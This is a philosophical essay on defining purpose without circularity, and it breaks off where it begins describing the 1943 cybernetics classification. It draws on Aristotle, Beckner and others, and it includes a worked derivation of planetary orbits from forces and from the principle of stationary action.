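# Defining purpose without circularity, and why explanations of purpose turn to history

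## Explaining how and explaining what for

Teleology is the study of ends and purposes, including what things are for and what people, animals and perhaps machines aim at. The word comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. A teleological explanation explains something by the end it serves or tends towards. A mechanistic explanation explains how it happens, using earlier states and the rules by which they change. Many events have both kinds of explanation, and one of the oldest examples in philosophy is a man sitting down.

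In Plato's *Phaedo* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates is in prison at Athens, awaiting execution. He imagines someone explaining why he is sitting there by describing his anatomy. His bones move at the joints, his sinews tighten and slacken, and so his legs bend. Socrates doesn't deny any of this, but he complains that it leaves out the real cause, which is that the Athenians thought it best to condemn him and he thought it best to stay and take the penalty. Had he thought otherwise, he says, the same bones and sinews would have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago.

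The two explanations support different predictions. Someone who knows about the sinews can predict how a leg will move when a given muscle contracts, and what Socrates will be unable to do if a tendon snaps. But his legs would work just as well on the road to Megara, so knowing the anatomy doesn't help predict where he will be tomorrow. Someone who knows Socrates' reasons for staying can predict that he will still be in the cell, even if a friend offers to bribe the jailer, but can't predict which muscles he will use to shift his weight.

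Plato concludes that the bones and sinews are not a cause, only something without which the real cause could not operate. This conclusion is a little hasty, because a mechanistic explanation could go beyond the sinews to the nerves and the brain. A complete one would presumably include whatever in Socrates's brain amounted to his decision, and would then predict that he stays. But it would still lack any statement that staying was what all this activity was for.

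The American psychologist William James illustrated the difference by comparing how iron filings and Romeo respond to an obstacle, in a passage of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reprints. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever. Romeo climbs the wall that separates him from Juliet. Similarly, bubbles rising through water lodge under an upturned jar, while a frog in the same place searches until it finds the rim. The filings' path is fixed, but with Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed". So anyone who knows the end can predict the outcome across many obstacles without a fresh calculation for each, though they won't know the route. The contrast is less sharp than James made it, since a bubble can also get past some obstacles, such as a pebble, by sliding round them.

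Physicists can perhaps do without explaining things by their purpose, but biologists would find it hard. In *Teleology*, Matthew Tugby (2024) gives the example of the thymus, whose function biologists were still investigating in the 1960s. Their answers led to important work in immunology, and from there to research on cancer, autoimmune disease and transplant rejection.

### Aristotle's four causes

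In the *Physics*, Aristotle made explanation by ends one of four kinds of "cause". The word is likely to mislead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* suggests thinking of a cause as a type of explanation, an answer to a "why" question. The material cause of a bronze statue is the bronze. Its formal cause is the shape that makes it a statue. Its efficient cause, the source of the change, is the art of casting that the sculptor has mastered. Its final cause is the finished statue, since the sculptor makes the model, prepares the mould and pours the metal for the sake of it. Aristotle's everyday example is a man out walking, where "to be healthy" is a good answer to the question of why he walks.

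Aristotle thought that a final cause does not need a mind. He argued that spiders spin webs and plants send their roots down for nourishment without deliberating. He also considered an opponent who compares teeth to rain. Rain falls because vapour cools, and it only happens to make the corn grow. Perhaps front teeth likewise happen to come up sharp, and animals with less convenient teeth died. Aristotle replied that teeth regularly come up like this, that coincidences are not regular, and that teeth must therefore grow for a purpose.

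The reply overlooks that something can happen regularly without being for anything, as Aristotle's own example of frequent rain in winter suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him more charitably, as asking why teeth regularly fit what the animal needs. That is a much better question, but "because they are for chewing" does little to answer it until someone explains how a benefit could have anything to do with the growth of a tooth.

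### Intention, goal-directedness and function

"Purpose" covers several things that can exist without one another. An intention is a purpose that an agent has in mind. Goal-directedness is behaviour organised to reach or keep some state, whether or not anyone has that state in mind. A function is what a part, trait or tool is for. For example, William Harvey, the physician who described the circulation of the blood, wrote in 1616 that the heart's chief function was to pump blood through the arteries to the extremities (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, 1996).

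Morton Beckner's encyclopedia article *Teleology* (1967) shows why the distinctions matter. A pilot who watches a rocket follow his plane through every evasive turn will have no doubt about the rocket's goal, but he won't be inclined to credit it with thoughts, so behavior can be goal-directed without being intentional. Excreting urine is a function of the kidney, but on Beckner's account it is not goal-directed, because the kidney does not steer towards a target as a mammal's temperature control does. A male moth homes in on the scent of a female. If the scent is on a surface coated with insecticide, his flight is still goal-directed, but it kills him and serves no function on this occasion.

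These are only working labels. "Organised so as to" and "what it is for" already contain the idea of purpose, so a definition of purpose has to replace them with other words.

### Five test cases

Five cases make a reasonable test of any replacement.

- A woman walks to a shop. Roadworks have closed her usual street, so she takes another. She has an intention, and she could say what it is.
- A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C. In a simple model, a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts bends as the room warms and breaks the heater's circuit. As the room cools, the strip straightens and closes the circuit again. Most people will grant the thermostat a goal of some sort, but not a thought about 20 °C.
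- A marble rolls down the side of a bowl, overshoots, rolls back and settles at the bottom. Nudge it and it returns. Hardly anyone would say that it wants to be there, or that the bottom is its goal.
- A planet orbits a star. It never arrives anywhere. Gravity accounts for its motion, although physicists can also derive the orbit from a principle of least action, which sounds rather more like a purpose.
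- A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. It does both at every beat. Pumping is its function and the sound is not, however useful the sound may be to a doctor with a stethoscope.

The thermostat and the marble are hard to tell apart by their behavior, since both return to the same state after a disturbance. Beckner raises the same difficulty with a river, which keeps flowing toward the sea and goes around obstacles. The heart raises a different difficulty, which is how to decide which of two effects is its purpose. Counting how often each effect occurs will not settle this.

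Using these verdicts to test a definition assumes purpose from the start only if the definition itself includes them. A chemist can try out a new test for gold on pieces that everyone agrees are gold. The test is circular only if its instructions include "first make sure that the sample is gold". The verdicts can also be revised. Tugby asks that a theory of function preserve ordinary usage "at least roughly", and he is willing to consider that the water cycle might be goal-directed. A definition could give a surprising answer about one of the five cases and still be right, but we would need a reason to accept that answer.

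### Three ways to fail

Defining a goal as the state at which a system aims is true but useless, because "aim" is itself a purpose word. Someone who didn't know whether marbles have goals couldn't find out by asking whether marbles aim at anything. "The heart beats in order to keep the animal alive" has the same defect as an account of what functions are. Most purpose words are harder to spot. Beckner's example is the biologist's term "escape reaction", which covers flying up, crowding into dense schools, withdrawing into burrows and jumping into water. These movements probably have nothing relevant in common except that they help an animal avoid predators, so the term's meaning includes a function. "Error", "signal" and "regulate" may also presuppose a purpose.

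Beckner thinks that one apparent circle of this kind is harmless. The behavioural criterion for goal-directedness that he discusses is persistence towards a goal under varying conditions, which itself mentions a goal. In practice, he says, an investigator can guess at the goal, look for persistence and sensitivity to conditions, and revise the guess in light of the results. This is a fair description of how people find out what an animal is after. But if an investigator guesses that the bottom of the bowl is the marble's goal and releases the marble from several points on the rim, the guess looks better each time. The method helps to locate a goal where there is one, without establishing that there is one. Beckner accepts that behavioural criteria of this sort seem to give a necessary but not a sufficient condition for purpose.

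A definition of purpose can also rely on someone else's purposes. Under Beckner's own definition of function, for example, a part of an artifact has a function if it contributes to "a purpose for which the artifact S is designed". The handle of a pan is for gripping because it helps with cooking, and the pan is for cooking because its maker meant it for that. This seems right for pans, but it leaves the maker's purpose unexplained. Relying on an observer has the same result. If a thermostat has a goal whenever an engineer finds it useful to describe it as having one, then "useful" means useful for something the engineer wants to do. Such a definition may be a good part of a larger theory, but another part of that theory has to explain the maker's or engineer's purposes.

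The last way to fail is to be trivial, that is, to give a definition that every system satisfies. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), observes that whenever a physical system satisfies an implicit equation, the equation sets a constraint that someone could view as a kind of purpose. (An implicit equation states a condition that the outcome must meet, as opposed to a rule for working out the next step.) A marble at rest satisfies the condition that the bowl is level beneath it. Wolfram offers this as an observation about physics and not as a definition, and he would rather get rid of purposes altogether. Taken as a definition it would be hopeless, as a small piece of mathematics makes clear. Let x(t) be the path that some object actually followed. For any path y(t) that it might have followed over the same period, let

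C(y) = ∫ |y(t) − x(t)|² dt,

which is the squared distance between the two paths, added up over time. C is zero for the actual path and greater than zero for every other continuous path. The object has therefore minimised C, whatever it did. So has a stone lying in a field, and so has a newspaper blowing down the street. If having a purpose only means minimising some quantity or other, everything has a purpose and the word separates nothing.

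### Four demands

A good definition of purpose has to avoid all these problems. It should also attribute purpose to the woman but not to the marble or the planet, and give a principled answer about the thermostat.

It should also identify which result is the purpose. The woman's walk takes her to the shop, but it also wears down her shoes, and the thermostat burns fuel as reliably as it keeps the room warm. Philosophers of biology usually state this requirement as distinguishing functions from accidental benefits. The stock example, which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on biology, is a nose holding up a pair of glasses.

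The definition should also allow a purpose to go unachieved. The woman may find the shop shut. Beckner describes a man whose doctors have bypassed his bad kidneys with an artificial one, and says that the function of his own kidneys is still to excrete urine, though they fail to perform it. Aristotle had already said something similar about doctors who pour out the wrong dose, and about deformed animals. Not every philosopher accepts this requirement for functions, and some would say that a kidney that cannot excrete has lost its function. But it would be strange to conclude that the woman never meant to reach the shop because she didn't get there.

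Finally, the definition should not presuppose purpose, whether in a disguised word or in the unexplained aims of a designer.

A definition can easily meet some of these demands by giving up on others. Defining a system's goal as the state it ends up in uses no purpose words, but it gives the marble a goal. It also makes failure impossible, since a system that ended up somewhere else would have had a different goal. To allow for failure, a definition needs a standard that the actual outcome can fall short of. The obvious source of such a standard is somebody's plans, but plans already involve purpose, so the definition would be circular.

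### The end that has not happened yet

Explaining an action by its purpose also raises a problem about time. The woman is walking at ten o'clock because of her arrival at the shop at a quarter past. If "because" means that the arrival causes the walking, the effect comes fifteen minutes before its cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the biologist Ernst Mayr listed this problem in 1988 as one of four reasons why purpose remains controversial in biology. The other three were that purpose seems to involve a special life force, that it seems to conflict with mechanistic explanation, and that it attributes minds to things that have none.

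Even if causes could come after their effects, a future arrival at a shop could not explain the walk there. Imagine two women who set out in exactly the same state of mind along two exactly similar streets. One reaches her shop. The other turns the last corner and finds that hers burned down in the night. Their walks are identical until that corner, so whatever explains the first ought to explain the second. Arrival cannot explain both, because the second woman never reaches her shop, and an event that never happens causes nothing.

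Tugby thinks the worry about backwards causation is a misunderstanding, for much the same reason. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, so saying what it is for doesn't imply that a future act of cutting influences it. He takes a claim about the knife's function to be at least partly about what the knife can do now. This seems right as far as it goes, but Tugby grants that it leaves hard questions about what makes a thing goal-directed. Present capability doesn't seem to be enough, since the marble can also roll to the bottom of the bowl.

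So an explanation that mentions a future end must depend on something that exists already or once existed. For the woman, the obvious candidate is her present thought of the shop, and for the thermostat it is the setting on the dial. The heart has neither thoughts nor a dial, and it both pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Someone who examined a single beat, however thoroughly, would find both effects but could not tell which one the heart is for.

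## A planet's orbit explained by forces and by least action

A planet has no thoughts and no dial, but one law of its motion seems to depend on where it is going. Newton's method starts from the planet's present position and velocity and works forward. The principle of least action starts from two points, one of which the planet has yet to reach, and finds the path between them by comparing it with other paths the planet might have taken. If any part of physics explains things by their ends, laws of this second kind, which physicists call variational principles, should. Yet the two methods give exactly the same orbit, and it isn't obvious that the second adds an aim to the first.

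### Least time and least action

The idea began in 1662, when the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat showed that light travels along the path that takes the least time, as Glick (2023) recounts in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*. The physicist Richard Feynman compared light to a lifeguard who has to reach a swimmer. Running is faster than swimming, so the quickest route covers more sand and less water than a straight line.

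Suppose that light starts at a height a above a pond and ends at a depth b below the surface, a horizontal distance d away. It moves at speed v₁ in air and v₂ in water. If it enters the water at a horizontal distance x from the start, the journey takes

t(x) = √(a² + x²)/v₁ + √(b² + (d − x)²)/v₂.

At the quickest crossing point the derivative of t is zero, which gives

sin α / sin β = v₁/v₂,

where α and β are the angles that the ray makes with the vertical in air and in water. This is Snell's law of refraction. René Descartes had already derived the law in 1637 from an analogy with colliding balls, with no mention of where the light would end up. Gottfried Leibniz thought Fermat's route much the better one. He suspected that Descartes would never have found the law his way if he hadn't heard of Snell's discovery in Holland. Leibniz may have been right about that, but it only shows that thinking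 about ends is a good way to find a law. In 1678 Christiaan Huygens proposed that light spreads as a wave, and from the wave one can derive Fermat's principle itself.

In a paper he read in 1744, Pierre Maupertuis agreed with Leibniz about ends but thought that Fermat had chosen the wrong one. Like Newton, he believed that light speeds up in a denser medium, in which case least time would bend the ray the wrong way. He proposed that light instead minimises a quantity he called action. For a particle of mass m and speed v, action is ∫ m v ds, the momentum added up over the distance travelled. Minimising v₁√(a² + x²) + v₂√(b² + (d − x)²) gives sin α / sin β = v₂/v₁, which bends the ray correctly if light is faster in water. Light is actually slower in water, so Fermat had the right quantity. However, someone who could see the bent rays but not time them could have attributed either aim to light.

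Maupertuis wanted his principle to cover more than optics. He called action "the true expense of Nature", and held that the Creator had arranged for nature to use as little of it as possible in everything that happens. Leonhard Euler, working independently, applied an equivalent principle to particles moving under forces and hoped that someone would trace it to final causes.

### The trouble with a thrifty nature

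Historians have usually attributed the decline of the idea that nature economises on action to philosophical attacks on final causes, or to Voltaire's satires of Maupertuis. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that it declined because nobody could turn it into consistent mathematics. The idea requires that action be a resource that can be used up or saved, that natural processes actually minimise it, and that the rule cover all of them. Each condition sounds reasonable but runs into difficulty once action is defined as ∫ m v ds.

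Action is unlike money, which has a definite zero and for which paying is different from receiving. Euler found that the sign of the action made no difference to his calculations and that there might be no principled way to fix its zero. Worse, the action can be written in terms of a quantity that Leibniz thought nature conserves. A particle covers a distance ds = v dt, so ∫ m v ds equals ∫ m v² dt, and m v² was Leibniz's *vis viva*, or living force. The mathematician Patrick d'Arcy fairly asked whether nature was meant to be saving this quantity or keeping it constant.

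D'Arcy and Jean d'Alembert also pointed out that light does not always take the path of least action. Their example was a concave mirror. If a semicircular mirror has a radius of 1 metre, with a lamp at one end of its diameter and an eye at the other, light can reach the eye by bouncing off the middle of the mirror, where it obeys the law of reflection. This path is 2.83 metres long. A bounce 30 degrees further round would shorten it to 2.73 metres. Since the light's speed doesn't change, the longer path also has more action and takes more time. Of all the routes made of two straight legs that meet at the mirror, the light takes the longest.

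Veldman doesn't think the mirror is decisive on its own, because a determined metaphysician could say that nature prefers a minimum and takes one whenever one exists. But that reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that the principle is universal, a claim that already faced other problems. When a lever balances, nothing moves, so the action is zero whatever the weights are. In a collision, the unknown is the velocity afterwards, not a path between two points. Maupertuis therefore wrote separate rules for light, collisions and levers, each minimising a slightly different quantity.

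Euler tried to prove that the rule for equilibrium and the original principle were equivalent. At one step he assumed that if nature is sparing at each instant, it must also be sparing over the whole movement. No theorem supports this, and Euler justified it by saying that nature intends to be thrifty. His result had the wrong sign, making the action greatest where it should have been least. He replied that the difference between a maximum and a minimum was "of no consequence in Nature itself". This reply seems inconsistent with his proof, which relied on nature being thrifty.

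This is a strong case against Maupertuis, who thought of action as something nature spends. It is less clear that the mathematics is what changed people's minds. Euler never publicly abandoned the teleological reading, and the main evidence that he lost faith in it is that he stopped writing about it after 1753. Joseph-Louis Lagrange was more explicit in 1788, when he complained that Maupertuis's applications were vague and arbitrary and called the principle "a simple result of the laws of Mechanics".

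William Rowan Hamilton gave the principle its modern form in the nineteenth century. In this form, action is kinetic energy minus potential energy, added up over the time that the motion takes. The actual path is one for which the action is stationary, which means that a small change to the path leaves the action the same to first order. Similarly, a landscape is level at the bottom of a valley, at the top of a hill, and at a mountain pass (a "saddle point"), where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others. The principle is still called "least action", although it only requires the action to be stationary.

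### The orbit from forces

A planet of mass m is at a distance r from a star of mass M, which we assume is heavy enough to be treated as fixed. Gravity pulls the planet towards the star with a force GMm/r², where G is the gravitational constant. Force equals mass times acceleration (Newton's second law), so the planet's mass cancels and its acceleration is GM/r².

The sun's gravity accelerates the Earth by about 0.006 metres per second per second. In one hour the Earth moves about 107,000 kilometres along its orbit and falls about 38 kilometres towards the sun from the straight line it would otherwise have followed. One can then calculate the next hour's motion from the Earth's new position and velocity. Repeating this gives the whole orbit without referring to any place the Earth has not yet reached.

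Calculus does the same with infinitely short steps. Let θ be the planet's angle around the star, and let a dot stand for a rate of change. The acceleration along the line to the star and the acceleration across it give two equations:

r̈ − rθ̇² = −GM/r²

d(r²θ̇)/dt = 0.

The second holds because gravity has no sideways pull. It means that h = r²θ̇ stays constant, which is Kepler's law that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. We can now use h to replace time with angle. Writing u for 1/r gives ṙ = −h du/dθ and r̈ = −h²u² d²u/dθ², and the first equation becomes

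d²u/dθ² + u = GM/h².

If θ is measured from the planet's closest approach, the solution is

r = (h²/GM) / (1 + e cos θ).

When 0 ≤ e < 1, this is an ellipse with the star at one focus. The eccentricity e is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a long, thin ellipse. The planet's position and velocity at any one moment determine h, e and the direction in which the ellipse points.

### The orbit from stationary action

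The second method begins by fixing a point A where the planet is at time 0 and a point B where it is at time T. Let K be the planet's kinetic energy, ½m|ẋ|², and let V be its potential energy, −GMm/r. (Textbooks usually write T for kinetic energy, but here T is a time.) The difference L = K − V is the Lagrangian, and the action is

S = ∫₀ᵀ L dt.

Let x(t) be the actual path. A neighbouring path is x(t) + εη(t), where ε is a small number and η is any smooth displacement that is zero at both ends, so that the new path also runs from A to B. The rate at which the action changes as ε moves away from zero is

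dS/dε = ∫₀ᵀ (mẋ·η̇ − ∇V·η) dt.

Here ∇V is the slope of the potential energy at the planet's position. Integrating the first term by parts turns this into

dS/dε = [mẋ·η]₀ᵀ − ∫₀ᵀ (mẍ + ∇V)·η dt.

The square bracket is zero because η is zero at A and at B. For the action to be stationary, the remaining integral must be zero for every possible η. Suppose that mẍ + ∇V were not zero at some moment. We could then choose an η that pointed the same way around that moment and vanished at all other times, and the integral would not be zero. So at every moment

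mẍ = −∇V,

which is Newton's law.

The same reasoning works for any coordinate q, and gives the Euler–Lagrange equation

d/dt (∂L/∂q̇) = ∂L/∂q.

The planet's Lagrangian in terms of distance and angle is L = ½m(ṙ² + r²θ̇²) + GMm/r. The Euler–Lagrange equation for r gives mr̈ = mrθ̇² − GMm/r², and the one for θ gives d(mr²θ̇)/dt = 0. Dividing both by m gives the two equations that came from forces, so the rest of the derivation is identical. *Keplerian orbits through the Conley-Zehnder index* (Kavle, Offin and Portaluri, 2019) derives the same ellipse from the same Lagrangian with a slightly different change of variables.

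Newton's method uses a planet's position and velocity to predict where it will go. Hamilton's finds the path between two endpoints that are already given, so an astronomer who wants to know where Mars will be next March can't use that position as B, because it is still unknown. The physicist can choose any point on the planet's path as B. The derivation used B only to make η vanish there, and B does not appear in the equation of motion, which depends on the slope of V at the planet's current position.

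The endpoints may not even determine the route. Suppose A and B are on opposite sides of a circular orbit, and T is half the planet's period. The planet could go round clockwise or anticlockwise, and both routes have the same action. More generally, Gray and Taylor (2007) explain in *When action is not least* that two different ellipses can typically connect the same two positions in the same time. To predict which one the planet will follow, one needs to know which way it is moving at the start.

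### Does the planet aim at least action?

Someone might accept all this but argue that the planet's goal is to keep the action as low as possible, wherever it is going, rather than to reach B. This is closer to what Maupertuis had in mind, and three calculations can test it.

**Tilting the path.** Take a circular orbit of radius a. The planet goes round at an angular speed n, where n² = GM/a³. Consider the stretch of its path from time 0 to time T, and compare it with a path that bulges slightly out of the plane of the orbit, with a height

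z = ε sin(πt/T).

The new path starts and ends in the same places as the old one. It requires extra movement up and down, which adds ½ż² to the kinetic energy per kilogram. It also takes the planet a little further from the star, which lowers −V by ½n²z² per kilogram, to the lowest order in ε. Adding up the difference over time gives a change in action per kilogram of

∫₀ᵀ (½ż² − ½n²z²) dt = (ε²T/4)(π²/T² − n²).

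For a quarter of a revolution, π/T is 2n and the change is positive, so the planet's real path has less action than the bulging one. The change is zero at half a revolution and negative beyond that. Over nine months of a circular orbit like the Earth's, a path that bulged by 1,000 kilometres would have about 130,000 joule-seconds less action per kilogram than the real one. That difference is tiny compared with the total, but the planet doesn't take the bulging path, as it ought to if it were trying to minimise its action.

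The reason is that if we tilt the whole orbit about the line through the starting point and the star, the tilted orbit meets the original again at the opposite point. *On the minimality of Keplerian arcs with fixed negative energy* (2019) uses the same rotation to reach a similar result for paths of fixed energy. Gray and Taylor compare the situation to a rubber band stretched along a great circle on a slippery globe. A band that reaches less than halfway round snaps back when someone pulls it aside, but one that reaches more than halfway can slide off round the back. They find that the limit for a planet is a full period if we consider only paths within the orbital plane, so the half-revolution limit depends on allowing the tilt. But a planet can move out of its plane, so there is no good reason to leave tilted paths out.

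The action isn't a maximum either. Adding very small, very fast wiggles to any path raises its kinetic energy while hardly changing its potential energy, so there is always a nearby path with more action. Past half a revolution, the orbit is therefore a saddle point. This is also a problem for a weaker view, mentioned by Veldman and going back to Leibniz, that natural processes always make some quantity as large or as small as possible. If that quantity is the action, the Earth's path over the past nine months is a counterexample, since it covers more than half a revolution.

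A defender of Maupertuis could limit the claim to shorter stretches of the orbit. Gray and Taylor show that a path is a possible motion exactly when all sufficiently short pieces of it have the least action, so the Earth does minimise its action over the next three months. It also does so over the next three seconds, and nothing about the Earth makes minimising action over one of these periods its purpose rather than the other. As the stretch becomes shorter, the comparison between paths involves less of the future, until all that remains is the planet's acceleration here and now, which Newton's law already described.

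**Comparing whole orbits.** Over a complete period τ, does least action at least explain why a planet has the orbit it has? Let a now be half the longest diameter of an ellipse. The planet's total energy per kilogram, ½v² − GM/r, is always −GM/2a, so

L/m = ½v² + GM/r = −GM/2a + 2GM/r.

To add this up over a period we need the average of 1/r. Astronomers locate a planet on its ellipse using an auxiliary angle E, for which r = a(1 − e cos E) and n dt = (1 − e cos E) dE. Dividing gives dt/r = dE/(na). The eccentricity has cancelled out, and the average of 1/r over a whole orbit is 1/a. The action per kilogram is then 3GMτ/2a. Since Kepler's third law makes GM equal to 4π²a³/τ², this is

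6π²a²/τ.

The Earth's action over one orbit is about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ joule-seconds per kilogram. It would be the same for a long thin orbit that took the Earth close to the sun and back each year, because every ellipse with the same period has the same semi-major axis, a. Least action therefore doesn't favour the Earth's nearly circular orbit over a thinner one. The shape depends on how the Earth was moving at some earlier time.

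The mathematician William Gordon proved a stronger result in 1977, which Fenucci (2026) states in *A generalization of Gordon's Theorem to arbitrary winding number*. Among closed loops in a plane that go once round the star in a given time, the loops with the least action are the Kepler ellipses with that period. These include the limiting case of an object that falls straight into the star and comes straight back out. So an orbit does minimise action among these loops, but ellipses of every other shape with the same period have the same action.

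The tie also depends on which loops are compared. A planet that sat motionless a very long way from the star would have almost no kinetic or potential energy, and so almost no action. The theorem excludes this case because it covers only loops that go round the star. In three dimensions this restriction no longer works, because the loop can slip off over the top of the star, and Kavle and colleagues note that Gordon's theorem breaks down there. Even in a plane, it matters how many times the loop goes round. Over two years the Earth goes round twice, with an action of 8.4 × 10¹⁶ joule-seconds per kilogram. A straight plunge into the sun and out again over the same two years would have an action of only 5.3 × 10¹⁶, so the Earth's orbit does not minimise action over that period. (This treats the sun as a point, and the plunge as the limit of paths that make two very tight turns around it.) According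 to Gordon's theorem, such plunges are the only minimisers for loops that go round more than once.

The same point holds if the law of gravity is changed slightly. Fenucci reports a theorem of Andrea Venturelli's about potential energies proportional to 1/r^α, where gravity has α = 1. Among loops that go round once, those with the least action are circles if α is between 1 and 2, and straight plunges if it is less than 1. But Newton's second law would still allow planets many other paths. Their starting positions and velocities would determine which path they followed, whether or not it had the least action.

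Suppose that a collision makes a planet in a circular orbit 1 per cent faster without changing its direction. The planet's energy increases, and the semi-major axis of its orbit, a, becomes 2.05 per cent larger. The planet now follows an ellipse with an eccentricity of about 0.02. For the Earth, the year would be 11 days longer and the greatest distance from the sun would increase by about 6 million kilometres. The planet would pass through the site of the collision on every orbit, but it would never return to the circle. After about 17 years, the Earth would be on the opposite side of the sun from where it would have been without the collision.

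Gray and Taylor observe that when a planet is nudged slightly, its new orbit at first diverges from the old one and then crosses it again, which matters a good deal for the survival of life on Earth. The planet stays near its old orbit, but it doesn't correct for the disturbance by settling back into that orbit, as a nudged marble settles back to the bottom of its bowl. Whether the marble's return is any sign of a goal is a separate question.

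If the planet's goal were stationary action rather than the circle, it could never fail, because its path under gravity always has stationary action, including after this collision and any later ones. The woman, by contrast, can fail to reach her shop. If astronomers ever found a planet whose action wasn't stationary, they would look for a missing force or conclude that the principle of least action was wrong, rather than say that the planet had made a mistake.

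The principle of least action is a genuine law because it rules out almost every path, and physicists can write down the formula for action in advance rather than inventing a quantity afterwards to fit whatever path an object took. But the principle applies equally to a thrown stone and a swinging pendulum, so a definition of purpose that relied on it would imply that they have purposes too.

### What the principle explains

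The physicists Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam say in *Variational Principles in Dynamics and Quantum Theory* (1968), which Glick quotes, that physical laws can generally take either form and that the choice "depends on convenience alone". They dismiss further discussion as metaphysical daydreaming. The two derivations of the orbit largely support their view, since both lead to the same pair of equations.

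But two laws can predict the same orbits without being equally general. Max Planck thought more highly of the principle of stationary action, giving it "the highest position among physical laws", because it had survived relativity. Einstein's theory changed the relation between force and motion, but physicists could keep the principle and change the formula for L. Its generality seems a good reason for a physicist to prefer the principle, but not a reason to believe in purposes, because the more kinds of system a principle covers, the less we can use it to tell which of them have aims.

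There was still a puzzle about how the principle could work at all. Feynman put it in terms of light and the path of least time. It is easy to understand one thing causing the next, he said, but how does light find the right path? "Does it smell the nearby paths, and check them against each other?" His own formulation of quantum theory suggests an answer. To find the probability that a particle will go from A to B, one considers every path between them. Each path contributes a complex number proportional to

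e^(iS/ħ),

where S is the action of that path and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. We can picture this number as an arrow. All the arrows have the same length, and the action determines which way each one points. One then adds the arrows together, and the square of the total's length gives the probability.

Most neighbouring paths differ in action by far more than ħ, so their arrows point in all directions and cancel out. Near a path of stationary action, small changes in the path hardly affect the action, so the arrows line up and add together. If we treat the Earth as a single particle and follow it for three months, the formula from the tilting calculation shows that a bulge of about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ metres, far smaller than a proton, is enough to reverse the arrow. Only paths indistinguishable from the orbit therefore contribute to the sum. The arrows line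 up wherever the action is stationary, whether it is a minimum or a saddle point. Anyone who claimed that planets really aim at least action would have to explain away the saddle points.

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argues in *Causation in Science* (2018) that this removes the teleology from least action for good. As Glick reconstructs her argument, the principle follows as a limiting case from Feynman's theory, which has no teleology, so the principle has none either. Glick objects to nearly every step. The derivation takes ħ to zero, but the real ħ is small and nonzero. The agreement between two theories in a limit doesn't show which explains the other. And the paths run through an abstract space of configurations, so it is not clear that "interference" between them is a physical process like ripples meeting on a pond. Feynman seems to have treated the paths as a device for making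 predictions.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. The objection to setting small quantities to zero seems easy to answer, since physicists do this routinely and it rarely stops them from explaining things. The symmetry objection also seems easy to answer, since quantum theory covers how electrons behave where the classical principle fails.

Glick replies that the classical principle is more general in another respect, because it holds for many possible laws of motion and not only the actual one. But this doesn't make it less likely that quantum theory explains why the principle holds in our world.

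His best objection is that a principle can be derivative and still tell us something real about the world. If deriving a principle from something that does not mention purpose were enough to remove the purpose, Ben-Menahem's argument would also rule out the purpose of the woman on her way to the shop once someone worked out the physics of her brain. Feynman's sum over paths does remove the main temptation to believe in a purpose here. People wondered whether light had to compare paths because they could not see how else it could end up on the right one, whereas the woman's purpose never depended on such a puzzle.

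Glick himself thinks the principle is a constraint, in a sense he takes from the philosopher Marc Lange. Conservation of energy is the usual example. If a ball rolls down one side of a smooth valley and up the other, energy conservation explains why it can't climb higher than it started, without describing the forces along the way. The same explanation would work for different forces, as long as they also conserved energy. Glick thinks stationary action may work the same way, by limiting which laws of motion are possible. Such an explanation isn't causal, because it doesn't derive a later event from an earlier one. It doesn't need goals either, because both endpoints are among its premises and it explains the route between them.

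This account fits the planet well, but it is not yet established. Lange says that people have more often regarded the principle as a coincidence, a generalisation that happens to follow from the actual laws, and Glick accepts that physicists will have to settle the question. The answer makes little difference to the planet example, because the planet would have no aim on either view.

Some of Glick's reasons for denying that the principle has a purpose are less convincing. He follows Aristotle in expecting an end to be good or best, and finds nothing especially good about stationary action. But there is nothing especially good about 20 °C either, and people can aim at things that are bad for them. He also says that Fermat's principle, unlike least action, picks out the best path because the light arrives as quickly as possible, but the light in the concave mirror does not. He says that stationary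 action might be a maximum, which the wiggles rule out, although a saddle point serves his argument equally well.

Glick is still open to a broader sense of teleology, in which a constraint on a whole process could count even if the process isn't heading for any particular state. But this sense seems to have no clear limit. Conservation of energy is also a constraint on a whole process, so by the same reasoning every isolated system, such as a stone drifting through empty space, would have the purpose of keeping its energy constant.

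## Purpose defined by feedback and persistence, 1943 to 1992

Unlike a planet, a thermostat corrects for disturbances. If someone opens a window in winter, the room cools, the thermostat turns on the heater and the temperature rises again. Engineers call this negative feedback, in which a device measures how far something has moved from a target and acts to reduce the deviation. If having a goal just means correcting deviations in this way, goals are an ordinary part of physics, and explaining behaviour by a goal doesn't require a mind or a cause in the future.

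*The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, traces such devices to a water clock that Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic, designed in Alexandria in the third century BC. The clock kept its water level steady much as a modern toilet tank does, with a float that opens a valve when it sinks and closes the valve when the water lifts it.

The idea that purpose might be feedback owes much to a failed weapons project of the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between an actual state and an intended one. He and Bigelow extended the idea to animals and people with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

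### The classification of 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow examined an object's input and output and ignored how it was built. Input was any outside event that altered the object, and output was any change the object produced in its surroundings. They then classified behaviour in several steps.

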